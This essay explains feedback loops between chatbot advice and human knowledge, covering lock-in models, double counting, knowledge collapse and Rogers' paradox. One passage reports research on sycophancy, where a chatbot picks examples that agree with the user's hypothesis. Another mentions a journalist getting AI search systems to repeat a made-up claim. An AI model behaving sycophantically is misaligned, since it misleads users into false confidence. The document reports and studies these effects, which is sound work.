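# Feedback loops between AI advice and human knowledge

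## How AI advice and human knowledge feed each other

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly on text that people have written. They then adjust the models using people's judgements of which answers are good. Once a model is released, people ask it about their health, money, the news and what to buy. Some of its answers later influence what they write and how they judge other answers, and developers collect both for the next model. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes part of its input.

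In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) describe the general cycle, mainly for recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or product a user sees next. Users' choices become training data, and the trained system then influences what users choose. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models and ask whether a whole population could come to hold a false belief this way.

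The loop spreads correct claims as readily as mistaken ones. But a claim can seem better supported after passing through the loop, even though nobody has checked it along the way.

### One mistaken claim, once around

In a hypothetical case, a mountain spring carries a parasite that sickens about two in three people who drink from it. A hiker drinks from it, is lucky enough to feel fine the next day, and writes online that the water is safe.

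1. Two other people repeat the claim on their own sites. A developer collects the three pages along with billions of others, and the resulting model links the spring with safe water. Hardly anyone else has written about the place, so no other page contradicts them.
2. Over the next year a few thousand walkers ask the model whether they can drink there. It answers yes, in the same even tone it uses for the boiling point of water.
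3. Most of them do nothing further with the answer. A few dozen put it in a trip report, a forum reply or a local guide, and few of those mention that they got it from a chatbot.
4. The developer of a later model collects these pages too. Where the earlier model had three pages to learn from, this one has forty.

Nobody in this example lied, but nobody tested the water either. The middle of the example is the influence step, in which a model's answers change what people believe, write or choose. The end is the return step, in which what people then write or judge reaches a model. The loop needs both steps. If walkers ignore the answer, or the developer filters out their pages, the mistake stays about as common as it was.

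Fresh data can also counter it along the way. Fresh data are text or measurements that report what someone experienced or observed directly, such as a walker's written account of falling ill.

### Four ways back to the model

The forty pages took the slowest route, the web crawl, in which a program copies public pages and the developer trains the next model on them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish summaries of their training content for the EU's AI Act, and the dates in them show roughly how long this route takes. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) says that the crawl ended in December 2025 and the model reached the EU market on 23 April 2026, about four months later. For a later model, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the corresponding dates as May 2026 and 3 September 2026.

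OpenAI was still crawling the web for GPT-6 Astra when GPT-5.5 went on sale, so a trip report that someone wrote with GPT-5.5's help in late April could have reached the training data of a model released in early September. That delay is at the short end of the range. The Astra crawl goes back to 2013, so pages from its last month were added to thirteen years of earlier ones.

Preference data are human ratings of answers, or choices between them, which developers use to train a model further after its first training on text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, lists preference data and adds that feedback through thumbs buttons and the chats of users who allow it may also go into training. A claim can reach a later model this way without anyone writing it down. A rater who has already heard from a chatbot that the spring is safe will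 tend to prefer the answer that agrees, and training on that choice makes the next model more likely to repeat the claim. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how long a rating takes to reach a released model. OpenAI dates some of Astra's data as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before release, but doesn't specify what kind of data it was.

Feedback through synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, doesn't involve people. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were among the models that wrote this material for GPT-6 Astra, so a mistake in any of them could pass to the newer model even if no user believed it. It is hard to say how often that happens with a fact like the spring's water. Much of the synthetic material that OpenAI describes is practice in skills such as reasoning and coding, or extra examples for languages and formats where they are scarce. The delay is roughly the time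 between one model and the training of the next.

Retrieval lets a model use new pages without further training. The model searches and reads current pages while it answers, so a page can influence answers as soon as it is in the search index, and AI output can feed back into AI answers within days. Kumari, in *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?*, gives the example of a gadget review. One site tests the gadget, an AI system summarises the review, a second site turns the summary into a buying guide and a third rewrites the guide. A chatbot that searches the web then finds several pages that agree, all based on the same test.

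Pranksters can also use this route. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes getting both companies' systems to tell people that he could eat more hot dogs than any other tech journalist, which he says took 20 minutes. A correction can arrive as quickly as the mistake did.

### One observation, counted five times

The hiker's good night is weak evidence that the water is safe. A drinker is about three times as likely to feel fine if the spring is clean as if it carries the parasite. Someone who started at even odds should therefore move to odds of 3 to 1 that the water is safe, a probability of 75%.

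Each independent observation multiplies the odds. If five hikers had each drunk there and felt fine, the odds would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243 to 1, which is a probability above 99%. If five pages all go back to the same hiker, the odds stay at 3 to 1. Anyone who mistakes those pages for reports from five hikers will still arrive at 243 to 1. This error is double counting, which means treating repeated reports of one observation as independent observations.

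Double counting does the most harm when better evidence turns up. Suppose a laboratory tests the water and the result favours contamination by 20 to 1. A reader who counted correctly goes from 3 to 1 in favour of the spring to 20 to 3 against it, and stops drinking. A reader who double counted ends at 243 to 20 in favour, still about 12 to 1 that the water is safe.

Pages on the web are seldom exact copies, and 243 to 1 is the extreme case. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates the values in between for three reports from one source, each correct 65% of the time. When the three agree, they count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, and as exactly one if they are copies. They count as 1.7 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and as about 1.3 if the correlation is 0.6. Loosely related pages add some evidence, so a rule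 of counting every source once sometimes discards evidence.

Two small models trained on a yes-or-no task made this error in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), even though the prompt stated which reports merely relayed earlier ones. Eight relays that added no evidence should not have changed the answer, but they moved it by about one unit of log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) on average. One honest 3 to 1 observation is worth 1.1 units, so the eight repeats had nearly as much effect as a second hiker's observation. Extra training aimed at the problem removed about nine tenths of the drift. But the prompts supplied each report's provenance, the record of where a claim came from and which observation it rests on, and the walkers' trip reports have no such record.

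Users and developers can double count as well. Qiu and colleagues argue that users treat a chatbot as an objective third party even though it has been learning from people like them, and that developers treat ratings as independent of the model even though it has already influenced the raters.

### What books and search engines did differently

People took advice and copied mistakes long before computers. Pedreschi and colleagues mention librarians, friends and television advertising as sources of advice, and argue that AI recommenders make advice more pervasive, more persuasive, more traceable and faster to adapt, and make the whole system more complex.

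The most obvious difference with language models is that so many people consult so few systems. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI counts more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. If those people had consulted thousands of different books, the books would have contained different mistakes, and comparing them would have exposed some. Users of one model can all receive the same mistake in the same month. Five friends who agree on an answer may all have asked the same chatbot, in which case their agreement is little better evidence than one opinion.

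Search engines also concentrated readers, but they returned a list of pages, so a careful reader could notice when one page quoted another. A chatbot merges the pages into one answer, and even when it links to them, readers have less reason to open them. This way of searching is no longer marginal. OpenAI puts ChatGPT's search-like queries at about a fifth of Google's volume, though Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the company has not explained how it made the comparison.

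### When the loop amplifies

Whether a mistake grows depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one full turn of the loop multiplies an existing belief or error. Suppose that every 100 pages repeating the claim about the spring produce 120 new ones in the next round, through the model and its users. The gain is then 1.2, and the tenth round produces about 620 pages. With a gain of 0.8, the tenth round produces about 11, and the mistake dies out. Qiu and colleagues make the same distinction between self-amplifying and self-diminishing loops in a formal model of mutual trust.

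A gain below 1 still does some damage. With a gain of 0.8, the original 100 pages lead to 80 more, then 64, then 51, and the total approaches 500, five times as many as people would have written unaided.

How fast an error grows also depends on how often the loop runs. With a gain of 1.1, an error grows by 21% in a year if the loop runs twice, and to about 140 times its original size if it runs weekly. No real error would keep growing at the weekly rate, because growth slows once most of the interested people have heard the claim, but an error could still grow faster through retrieval with a small gain than through the crawl with a large one.

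A model's gain, or how strongly the feedback loop amplifies its errors, also varies by topic. A false claim about an obscure spring is less likely to be corrected, because few other pages describe the spring and few visitors bring a test kit, whereas anyone with a kitchen can check a claim about the boiling point of water.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

1. *Lock-in* is a state in which a belief or value is dominant and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. Walkers go on drinking after the laboratory has published its result.
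2. *Diversity loss* is a fall in the range of ideas a population expresses. Trip reports used to recommend six different springs and now they all recommend one.
3. *Model collapse* is the degradation of models trained on earlier models' output, with rare content lost first. The newest model has nothing useful left on little-known springs, whatever walkers believe.
4. *Knowledge collapse* is a shrinking of what people collectively know because they rely on AI instead of finding out. Nobody tests springs any more, since the chatbot always has an answer.

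Qiu and colleagues use diversity loss as a measurable sign of lock-in, and it can appear early. Diversity loss alone doesn't prove lock-in, because diversity also falls when people correct a mistake. Hardly anyone now argues that the Sun goes round the Earth, for example, because people learned that it doesn't.

Unlike the other feedback loops, knowledge collapse can happen even when the advice is good. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which general knowledge can vanish in the long run even though each person receives accurate recommendations. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a physician working through a difficult diagnosis. The effort helps the patient and, as a by-product, adds a little to medical knowledge. An AI system that supplies the diagnosis helps the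 patient without adding to that knowledge.

### Where the views part

Four views of where the loop leads cover most of the debate.

- The loop locks in false beliefs: it raises confidence in whatever people already think until evidence stops mattering.
- The loop reduces the supply of new knowledge: people who get good answers stop investigating, and the common stock runs down.
- Outside information keeps the loop in check: people check facts, measurements keep arriving, and models gain abilities that do not come from human text.
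- The design of the system decides the outcome: in Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, one global system that updates quickly on beliefs it helped to shape cannot reliably improve learning, while slow updating or separate local systems can.

People who fear lock-in and people who trust outside information to prevent it largely agree on the mechanism, but disagree about whether the feedback loop's gain stays above 1 once fresh data counteract it. The answer depends on how far AI answers change what people believe and write, and on how much of the changed material goes back into training data. Qiu and colleagues themselves leave open how strong the opposing forces are.

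The argument about new knowledge holds only if people sharply cut their own effort once AI meets their immediate needs. It doesn't require a false claim or a gain above 1. The argument from design assumes that developers can partly set the gain by choosing how often they retrain and on whose text. Its weak point is that real systems may not respond to those choices as the model does.

If the next water test corrects a mistake about a spring, the mistake is only a nuisance. The stronger warnings about feedback loops also apply only if mistakes persist after such tests.

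## The view that the loop locks in false beliefs

Anyone who expects false beliefs to lock in has to explain why better evidence wouldn't correct them. Qiu and colleagues give the most developed explanation, in a formal model presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Everyone in the model keeps measuring, reports honestly, and combines evidence by the usual rules of probability, but the group can still become certain of a wrong value by counting the same evidence more than once.

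### Private readings and stated beliefs

The members of the group want to know one fixed number, such as the temperature of the mountain spring. In every round, each takes a reading that differs from the true temperature by a random error.

Each member has a private belief, which is the average of their own readings, and an aggregate belief, which also includes what other members have said. Members share only the aggregate belief, so a listener who is told "nine degrees, and I'm certain" can't tell how much of the certainty comes from the speaker's thermometer and how much from what the listener told the speaker earlier.

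The model measures certainty by precision, which is one divided by the variance of a belief. If every thermometer is equally good, each reading can count as one unit. After hearing from the others, member i has a certainty of

q_i(t+1) = p_i(t+1) + Σ_j w_ij × q_j(t)

Here p_i is member i's private certainty, q_j is the certainty member j stated in the previous round, and w_ij is how much i trusts j. The new aggregate belief is an average of i's private belief and the others' stated beliefs, each weighted by its term in this sum.

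The trust values form the trust matrix, a table with one row and one column for each member. A value of 0 means i never hears j or ignores what j says. A value of 1 means i takes j's certainty at face value, and 0.1 means i counts only a tenth of it. Values can exceed 1 when a member trusts another more than themselves.

Qiu and colleagues represent a chatbot by filling in the table for one AI and N−1 people who talk only to the AI. Each person trusts the AI by an amount λ₂. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, which stands for how strongly developers train it on users' preferences.

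The people count the same evidence twice because they take the AI for an independent source. Suppose Anna measures the spring's temperature as nine degrees on Monday and tells the chatbot. On Tuesday the chatbot tells her the spring is probably at nine degrees, partly because she said so. She becomes more certain, and on Wednesday she tells the chatbot that she is.

### The threshold

Whether this matters in the long run depends on the product (N−1)λ₁λ₂, which is the loop gain. When the AI shares one unit of certainty with N−1 people, each gains λ₂ units. When they report back, the AI gains λ₁ times what each of them gained, for a total of (N−1)λ₁λ₂ units. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's beliefs reach the true value if the product is 1 or less, and with probability 1 never do if it is above 1.

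In the worked example, N is 101. If both trust values are 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. The group still finds the true temperature, but becomes far too confident before it does. If both values rise to 0.11, the product is 1.21 and the group locks in a false belief. If both are 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the group doesn't lock in.

These trust values are low enough that people who hold them might seem careful. In a group of a hundred, if each person counts slightly more than a tenth of what a chatbot seems to know, that is enough to lock in a false belief. In 15 numerical runs of the model at each setting, the group approached the truth when the product was 0.9 and settled on a false value every time when it was 1.1.

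The theorem covers any pattern of trust, including people who talk to each other. It replaces the product (N−1)λ₁λ₂ with the spectral radius of the trust matrix, which is the factor by which certainty grows each round in the long run. For the chatbot table, that factor is the square root of the product, because a full turn of the loop takes two rounds, one from the people to the AI and one back. Trust values of 0.11 therefore multiply certainty by 1.1 each round.

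### Why new readings don't rescue the group

The effect on new evidence shows most clearly in a simpler loop, where one person hears only an echo of their own previous belief, multiplied by a gain w each round. Their certainty follows the rule q_t = t + w × q_(t−1). By round t, the reading from round s has a weight of

1 + w + w² + … + w^(t−s)

and the newest reading has a weight of 1.

If w is 0.9, the sum never exceeds 10, so all the readings together weigh at most ten times as much as the newest one. As new readings arrive, the old ones lose influence and the average moves to the true temperature.

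If w is 1.1, the weight of every old reading grows without limit, by about 10% a round once the loop has run for a while, while a new reading still starts at 1. Each reading's share of the total weight approaches a fixed value, which is 0.1/1.1^s for the reading from round s. That is about 9.1% for the first reading and 8.3% for the second. The first ten together keep 1 − 1/1.1¹⁰, or about 61%, for ever. All the readings after round 100, however many there are, together have less than 0.01%.

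| Gain per round | Weight of the first ten readings after 100 rounds | Their weight after 1,000 rounds | Certainty after 100 rounds, in readings | Real accuracy after 100 rounds, in readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 10% | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 1% | 910 | 96 |
| 1.0 | 19% | 2% | 5,050 | 75 |
| 1.1 | 61% | 61% | about 1.5 million | 21 |

The last two columns compare how sure the person is with how sure they should be. At a gain of 0.9, they are as confident as someone with 910 independent readings, but their estimate is about as good as the average of 96 independent readings. This overconfidence does little harm to the estimate. At a gain of 1.1, they are as confident as someone with 1.5 million independent readings, but their estimate never gets better than the average of 21.

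An average of 21 readings is still fairly accurate. The theorem shows that the error never disappears, but it doesn't show that the error is large. Under the same equations, the 101-member group with trust values of 0.11 reaches a final belief about as accurate as an average of 1,270 readings, which the group collects in 13 rounds. If a group locks in on a temperature that is wrong by a few hundredths of a degree, its belief is false only in a strict mathematical sense.

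The serious case is when the early evidence is wrong in the same direction for everyone. Suppose the thermometers in the first 50 rounds all come from a faulty batch and read one degree too warm, and everyone after that gets a good one. After 5,000 rounds, the error falls to a hundredth of a degree both without a loop and with a gain of 0.9. With a gain of 1.1, it stays at 0.99 degrees, because the readings from the good thermometers together have less than 1% of the weight. Many scientific mistakes began with a flawed instrument or an unrepresentative sample, so this worry is reasonable.

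The printed theorem has a slip in its notation. It gives conditions under which the private mean, μ̂, fails to reach the true value. But μ̂ is a plain average of someone's own readings, so it reaches the true value whatever the others believe. The proof in the appendix uses the aggregate belief, ν̂, and the theorem makes sense if Qiu and colleagues meant ν̂ in its statement too.

### The size of the group

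Taken literally, the threshold becomes easier to cross as more people use the same AI. With a million users, trust values just above 0.001 would be enough. Qiu and colleagues warn against this reading in a footnote, arguing that people trust others less as the group grows. They add that a poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a private talk with five friends.

The footnote concerns the people, but how the AI combines what they tell it matters as much. In the model, the AI adds up its users' certainty, so if a hundred people are each fairly sure, it becomes very sure. That would be right if they had reached their views separately. If the AI instead averaged their certainty, giving each of the hundred a weight of 1/100, the product would shrink to λ₂ alone. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI's certainty more than their own, at any group size.

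Real language models probably fall somewhere between adding and averaging. A model usually assigns a higher probability to a claim that appears on forty pages than to one that appears on three, which resembles adding. But nobody has estimated λ₁ for a deployed chatbot, so we can't tell from the number of users which side of the threshold the world is on.

### A simulation with opinions in words

Temperatures have a true value and come as numbers, whereas most of the beliefs that people worry about are opinions in ordinary language. Qiu and colleagues therefore also ran a simulation with 100 agents and one authority. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, played all of them. (An appendix names a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the authority.)

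The four topics come from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. One is whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by staying on the US Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis. The others are the decline of public discourse since Trump's first election, the benefits of a shrinking population, and the Citizens United ruling on election spending.

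1. An agent tells the authority what it believes. The authority sees this belief together with beliefs from the rest of the group and replies with a belief of its own.
2. The agent's next prompt describes the authority as an expert, gives the agent's level of trust in it, and asks for an updated belief in fewer than ten words.
3. GPT-4.1, a larger model, places each belief on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

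The agents began the Ginsburg topic in two camps, with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all were at about 0.9. The group ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic and in all eight runs the paper reports.

The instructions partly explain the extreme endings. Under the prompt, agents must take an unambiguous stance and may not call the issue complex. One agent in the published transcripts began with the view that Ginsburg's pride had ruined her legacy. After the authority praised her resilience and dedication, the agent concluded that her resilience justified staying, although its prompt described its trust in the authority as only "slightly elevated". In the formal model, someone with modest trust moves part of the way toward the authority's view, but an agent that is limited to ten words and not allowed to hedge can do little except keep its view or switch sides.

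This doesn't explain why the agents all ended up on the same side. The feedback loop might explain it if it amplified whichever opinion was ahead early on. But all 100 agents were copies of one model, and if GPT-4.1-Nano leans slightly towards defending Ginsburg, each copy would drift that way over 200 rounds even without a loop. Rerunning the same topic with the starting opinions reversed would help to separate the two explanations. The group should reach the opposite extreme if the loop amplifies an early lead, and the same extreme if the model's leaning causes the drift. Qiu and colleagues report that groups reached an extreme from different starting points, but that doesn't settle whether the winning side was the one most agents started on.

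In a variant in the paper's appendix, the agents follow simple rules for updating probabilities, and only the authority is a language model. The group started at around 0.5 on whether Barack Obama was a good president and became confident that he was, reaching 0.89. The rule-following agents can't have had political leanings of their own, but the authority still could have.

An earlier version of the simulation gave less support to this view. In it, 100 users consulted a chatbot tutor and added what they learned to a shared list of statements, which the tutor also read. In two of three runs, the list ended up entirely about one topic, research integrity in one run and the thalamus (a part of the brain) in the other. But the list could hold only 100 items, and when Qiu and colleagues removed that limit, the lock-in disappeared. They attributed the lock-in to the limit and dropped the design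 but, to their credit, published the result. The loop between users and tutor was still running in the unlimited version, so such a loop doesn't always cause lock-in.

The published simulation is best read as showing that language models under these instructions can come to agree through conversation. Nobody tuned the agents to match how people change their minds, and the agents never received new evidence, so the simulation can't show whether their consensus would have survived it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and want future simulations to include both an authority and new evidence. They also looked for a loss of diversity in real ChatGPT conversations and found mixed results.

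### Trust that changes

In the basic model, everyone trusts the AI equally and that trust never changes, but real users learn. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who base their trust on the answers they get and on watching one another. Such a population can end up relying on AI only where reliance is warranted, but it can also become sceptical of AI in general or stop checking its answers. Feedback that discourages checking drives the shift to overreliance, rather than simply the number of connections people have.

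Qiu and colleagues anticipated the objection and extended their theorem to cases where trust in the AI differs from person to person and changes from round to round. The new gain is each person's trust in the AI multiplied by the AI's trust in that person, summed over everyone. Lock-in still follows if this sum always stays above some fixed number greater than 1 and the changes in trust between rounds are always "sufficiently small", though they give no figure for this limit.

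The extension covers trust that drifts or differs between people, but not people who abandon a chatbot after it has embarrassed them, because it assumes that the gain never falls below 1. In the model, when the gain is below 1, inherited certainty shrinks every round and new readings regain their influence, so lock-in ends if people lose enough trust in the chatbot.

The people in the model have a reason to lose trust. After a thousand good readings, someone's own notebook would show a temperature for the spring a full degree below the figure everyone quotes, but people in the model never compare the two. In real life a few would, and some would start to ask why the two figures differ.

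There are two replies to this. Most people who ask a chatbot about a spring, a medicine or a war have no records of their own to check its answer against. Those who do might decide that their thermometer was wrong rather than the chatbot. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) argues, on conceptual grounds, that beliefs people take over from AI become the background against which they interpret later evidence. On this account, evidence loses influence even on someone who never double counts. The formal model leaves out this effect.

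Users' trust in an AI could also rise when it shouldn't. Huang and colleagues simulated users whose trust moves 40% of the way towards the AI's displayed confidence each round, and who pass on more copies of its claim when trust and confidence are high. The copies contain no new evidence, but they can raise the AI's confidence, which leads users to pass on even more copies. Training their two small models to use provenance reduced the resulting errors by 65% to 77% in one model and by 79% to 91% in the other. The simulation lasted only three rounds, too few to show lock-in.

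An experiment suggests that people trust AI advice only partially. According to *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), perfectly calibrated users who knew how accurate they and the AI were would all have followed its verdict on whether a news story was true. Actual users followed it only some of the time. Even this partial trust did damage. When the AI was wrong, the groups that saw its verdict fell well below 50% accuracy, while the group without it stayed around 54%. The experiment doesn't measure trust in the units of the lock-in model, so it is unknown whether users' trust was above or below 0.1 in that model.

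### People who discount an echo

Someone who knew that the chatbot was partly repeating their own views could subtract their contribution, and the loop would no longer reinforce their beliefs. The model's trust values are a cruder remedy. They let people treat the AI's readings as noisier than claimed, which lowers the loop's gain but doesn't identify the information they have already counted.

There are good reasons to doubt that people would do the subtraction. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user, can mislead even a rational user within a single conversation. If someone suggests a hypothesis and the chatbot selects examples that fit it, a user who wrongly assumes the examples are independent of what they said becomes surer with each one but learns nothing about the world. This can happen even if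 the user has no bias of their own. The result supports the central assumption of Qiu and colleagues, and the effect requires no retraining.

The AI could do the discounting instead. Huang and colleagues measured how differently two models responded to a copied report and to a new observation. After ordinary training, the difference was only 3% of the correct amount in one model and 7% in the other. Provenance training raised these figures to about 78% and 77%.

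Larger models follow instructions to discount repeated reports. Shao and colleagues told models to count each source once, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed in all 744 cases where the reports from one source had independent errors. Obeying made their answers worse, because each of those reports added real evidence. The same instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when errors were independent and better when the reports were pure copies. A developer who wants to lower the loop gain this way has to know which reports are copies, and in this study too the prompts supplied that information.

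### An AI with its own evidence

The AI in the model already learns from something other than its users, since it takes its own reading every round, as the people do. Lock-in still happens because each reading adds a fixed amount of certainty, whereas the loop multiplies the existing certainty, so the loop's effect eventually outweighs that of the readings. Giving the AI a much better thermometer would bring the locked-in value closer to the truth, because the early readings would be better, but the value would still lock in.

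An AI's independent knowledge can keep the loop from locking in a false belief only if that knowledge is weighted heavily enough that the loop can't overwhelm it, or if people trust the group less when its belief conflicts with that knowledge. A certified laboratory result can work this way if everyone replaces their old estimate with it instead of averaging the two.

*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) models a network of AI agents that includes some such sources. These agents, called correctors, have verified evidence, stay at the true value and pull the others towards it. But a corrector needs time to read a claim and look up the evidence, so its correction responds to what the others believed some rounds earlier. If the delay is too long, the corrections can themselves make the group's beliefs unstable.

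## The view that the loop reduces the supply of new knowledge

In the lock-in model, everyone keeps taking measurements forever, even after they stop mattering. Real people have less reason to measure anything once a chatbot gives them a good answer for almost nothing. If enough people stop measuring, nobody produces the new data needed to correct old mistakes or show that the world has changed.

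### Cheap answers from the middle

Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) presents an early version of this argument. Language models learn from varied text, but their answers tend towards what is typical of it, so someone who asks a model instead of reading widely saves effort but meets a narrower range of ideas. Peterson simulated a community whose members choose between traditional and AI-assisted ways of learning. With the simulation's default settings, a 20% discount on the AI-assisted route put public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount did. People could avoid this by seeking out unusual sources, but only if they thought the effort worthwhile.

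The figure of 2.3 comes from the settings of a simple model, and Peterson was writing about the AI of 2024. How much later models narrow what they pass on depends partly on how developers select training text. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained OPT-125m, a small language model, for ten generations on text written by the previous generation. The last training set had 57% as many rare words as the first when each generation learned from a random half of that text, and 5% as many when each learned from the half that the model rated most likely.

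### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

The argument doesn't need a narrow or inaccurate chatbot. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that AI gives each user accurate advice about their own situation, and general knowledge can still disappear in their model. (It is a working paper from February 2026 that had not been through peer review.)

General knowledge, such as which parasites live in mountain water and how to kill them, is useful to everybody. Context-specific knowledge, such as whether this spring is contaminated today, concerns one person's case. In the model, context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge. For example, an exact parasite count doesn't help a hiker who doesn't know which parasites are dangerous.

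Effort produces both kinds of knowledge at once, as it did for the physician with the difficult diagnosis. But a hiker who tests the spring only wants a drink, and one test adds almost nothing to the shared stock of knowledge, so the hiker doesn't consider the benefit to strangers when deciding whether to test.

The model measures the stock of general knowledge, X, as a precision, like certainty in the lock-in model. It changes from one period to the next by the rule

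1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + k × e(t)) + d

Here e is each person's effort, k is how much that effort adds once the community pools its results, and d is how much the world changes between periods. Effort raises X, while change lowers it because some of what people knew no longer applies.

AI affects the stock of general knowledge (X) only through effort (e). If an AI system already has a good deal of information about the spring, the hiker learns less from another test and so makes less effort. A smaller stock of general knowledge also discourages effort, because knowing about one's own case is then worth less, and the drop in effort reduces the stock further.

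### When the stock runs out

In the model, whether this ends in knowledge collapse depends on whether the elasticity of effort is above or below 4. This elasticity is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the return on it falls by 1%.

If an already small stock of knowledge halves, the effort needed to stop it shrinking further falls to a quarter, because a smaller stock loses less as the world changes. With an elasticity of 2, people halve their effort, which is still more than enough, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, and the stock keeps shrinking.

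Below 4, more accurate AI reduces the long-run stock of general knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. Above 4, a community can end up with either a high stock or none, depending on which side of a tipping point it starts. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Once accuracy passes a certain threshold, a high stock is no longer possible, so a small improvement in AI can eventually leave a community with no general knowledge.

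The number 4 comes from the model's formulas and isn't a constant of human behaviour. In an extension where a person's contribution to general knowledge grows with the square root of their effort, the dividing line moves to 8.

### Why better advice can do harm

More accurate advice always helps the person who receives it today. But as advice becomes more precise, further precision changes fewer decisions, while the general stock of knowledge shrinks and each loss does more damage because less is left. Welfare in the model therefore usually rises with AI accuracy up to a peak and then falls. This also happens when the elasticity is below 4, but without the sudden drop.

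The best precision can be close to the collapse threshold. In Acemoglu and colleagues' formula for very large communities, it is more than 80% of that threshold whenever the elasticity is above 4.

They suggest that a regulator could suppress AI advice until people have rebuilt the stock of knowledge, then permanently cap its accuracy. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for policymakers, calls the first stage a temporary moratorium. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider a general cap politically unworkable, since no company gains by making its own product worse. They prefer the model's other remedy, which is to improve how people pool what they find out. In the model, this always helps, but the benefit grows slowly with the number of people sharing knowledge. For large communities, sharing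 among a million people rather than a thousand only about doubles the AI precision the community can tolerate.

### What the critics dispute

Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort on which collapse depends. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to differ widely between fields. Doctors, lawyers and engineers face liability and have licences and reputations to protect, and many of them care about being good at their work, so they won't stop learning just because AI gives good answers. Acemoglu and colleagues accept part of this, noting that compulsory medical training makes effort less elastic. The remaining disagreement is about how much shared knowledge comes from these professions and how much comes from people who only wanted to solve their own problems.

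Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing firms or teams that receive AI assistants at different times and counting their members' public contributions. As they admit, this would measure the short-run response, whereas collapse depends on what people do over many years.

Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that everyone in the model is the same. Real communities include people with decades of experience who maintain knowledge for the sake of apprentices, dependents or their own standing. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in human evolution helped keep the young alive after their own childbearing years. AI advice doesn't remove these experienced people's reasons to contribute, so they keep adding some general knowledge even if every novice stops contributing.

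A steady inflow of this kind keeps the stock of knowledge above zero. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this for an inflow of synthetic data, and Robbins points out that the mathematics is the same. But in that version of the model, better AI still lowers the stock, so a community could settle at a very low level. Experienced people also start as novices, so if novices stop learning, the supply of experts shrinks a generation later.

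AI can produce general knowledge too. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are now available to every biologist, and add that an AI assistant can help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. The synthetic-data extension only partly addresses this objection, because it holds the amount of machine-made knowledge fixed while AI advice improves. If that amount also grew fast enough as advice improved, the common stock of knowledge could rise.

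### Rogers' paradox

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers modeled a similar problem in a population whose environment sometimes changes. Some members work out for themselves how to behave, which takes effort but gives the right answer. Others copy someone from the previous generation without that effort, and are right only if that person was right and the environment hasn't changed since.

Copiers do well when they are rare, because most of the people they copy have learned for themselves. As copying spreads, copiers more often copy each other, and more of what they pick up is out of date. Copying stops spreading when it and learning for oneself work equally well. At that point, the average person is no better off than in a population without copying, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

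Le applies it to AI models. People in Le's model either find out a fact for themselves at a cost c, and are always right, or ask the current AI model for almost nothing. Both groups then write down what they believe, and the next model learns from their text. A fraction u of all facts changes between one release and the next. If copying itself adds no errors, the AI's accuracy a follows

a(next) = (1 − u) × [f + (1 − f) × a]

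where f is the fresh share of the training text, the part written by people who found out for themselves.

### A worked case

Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1, finding it out takes effort equivalent to 0.3, and 5% of facts change between releases. Someone who finds out is always right, for a net gain of 0.70, while someone who asks the model has an average gain equal to its accuracy. Le's equation gives these long-run accuracies for different fresh shares.

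| Fresh share of the training text | AI accuracy | Which pays better |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | Asking |
| 30% | 0.85 | Asking |
| 12.3% | 0.70 | Neither |
| 5% | 0.49 | Finding out |

While most people still find things out themselves, the AI is very accurate, so it makes sense to ask it instead. Its accuracy falls as people switch, and if too many switch, some go back to finding things out. The population settles where the AI's accuracy equals 1 − c, here 0.70, and the fresh share is u(1 − c)/(c(1 − u)), or about 0.12. The average gain is also 0.70, the same as before anyone had an AI model.

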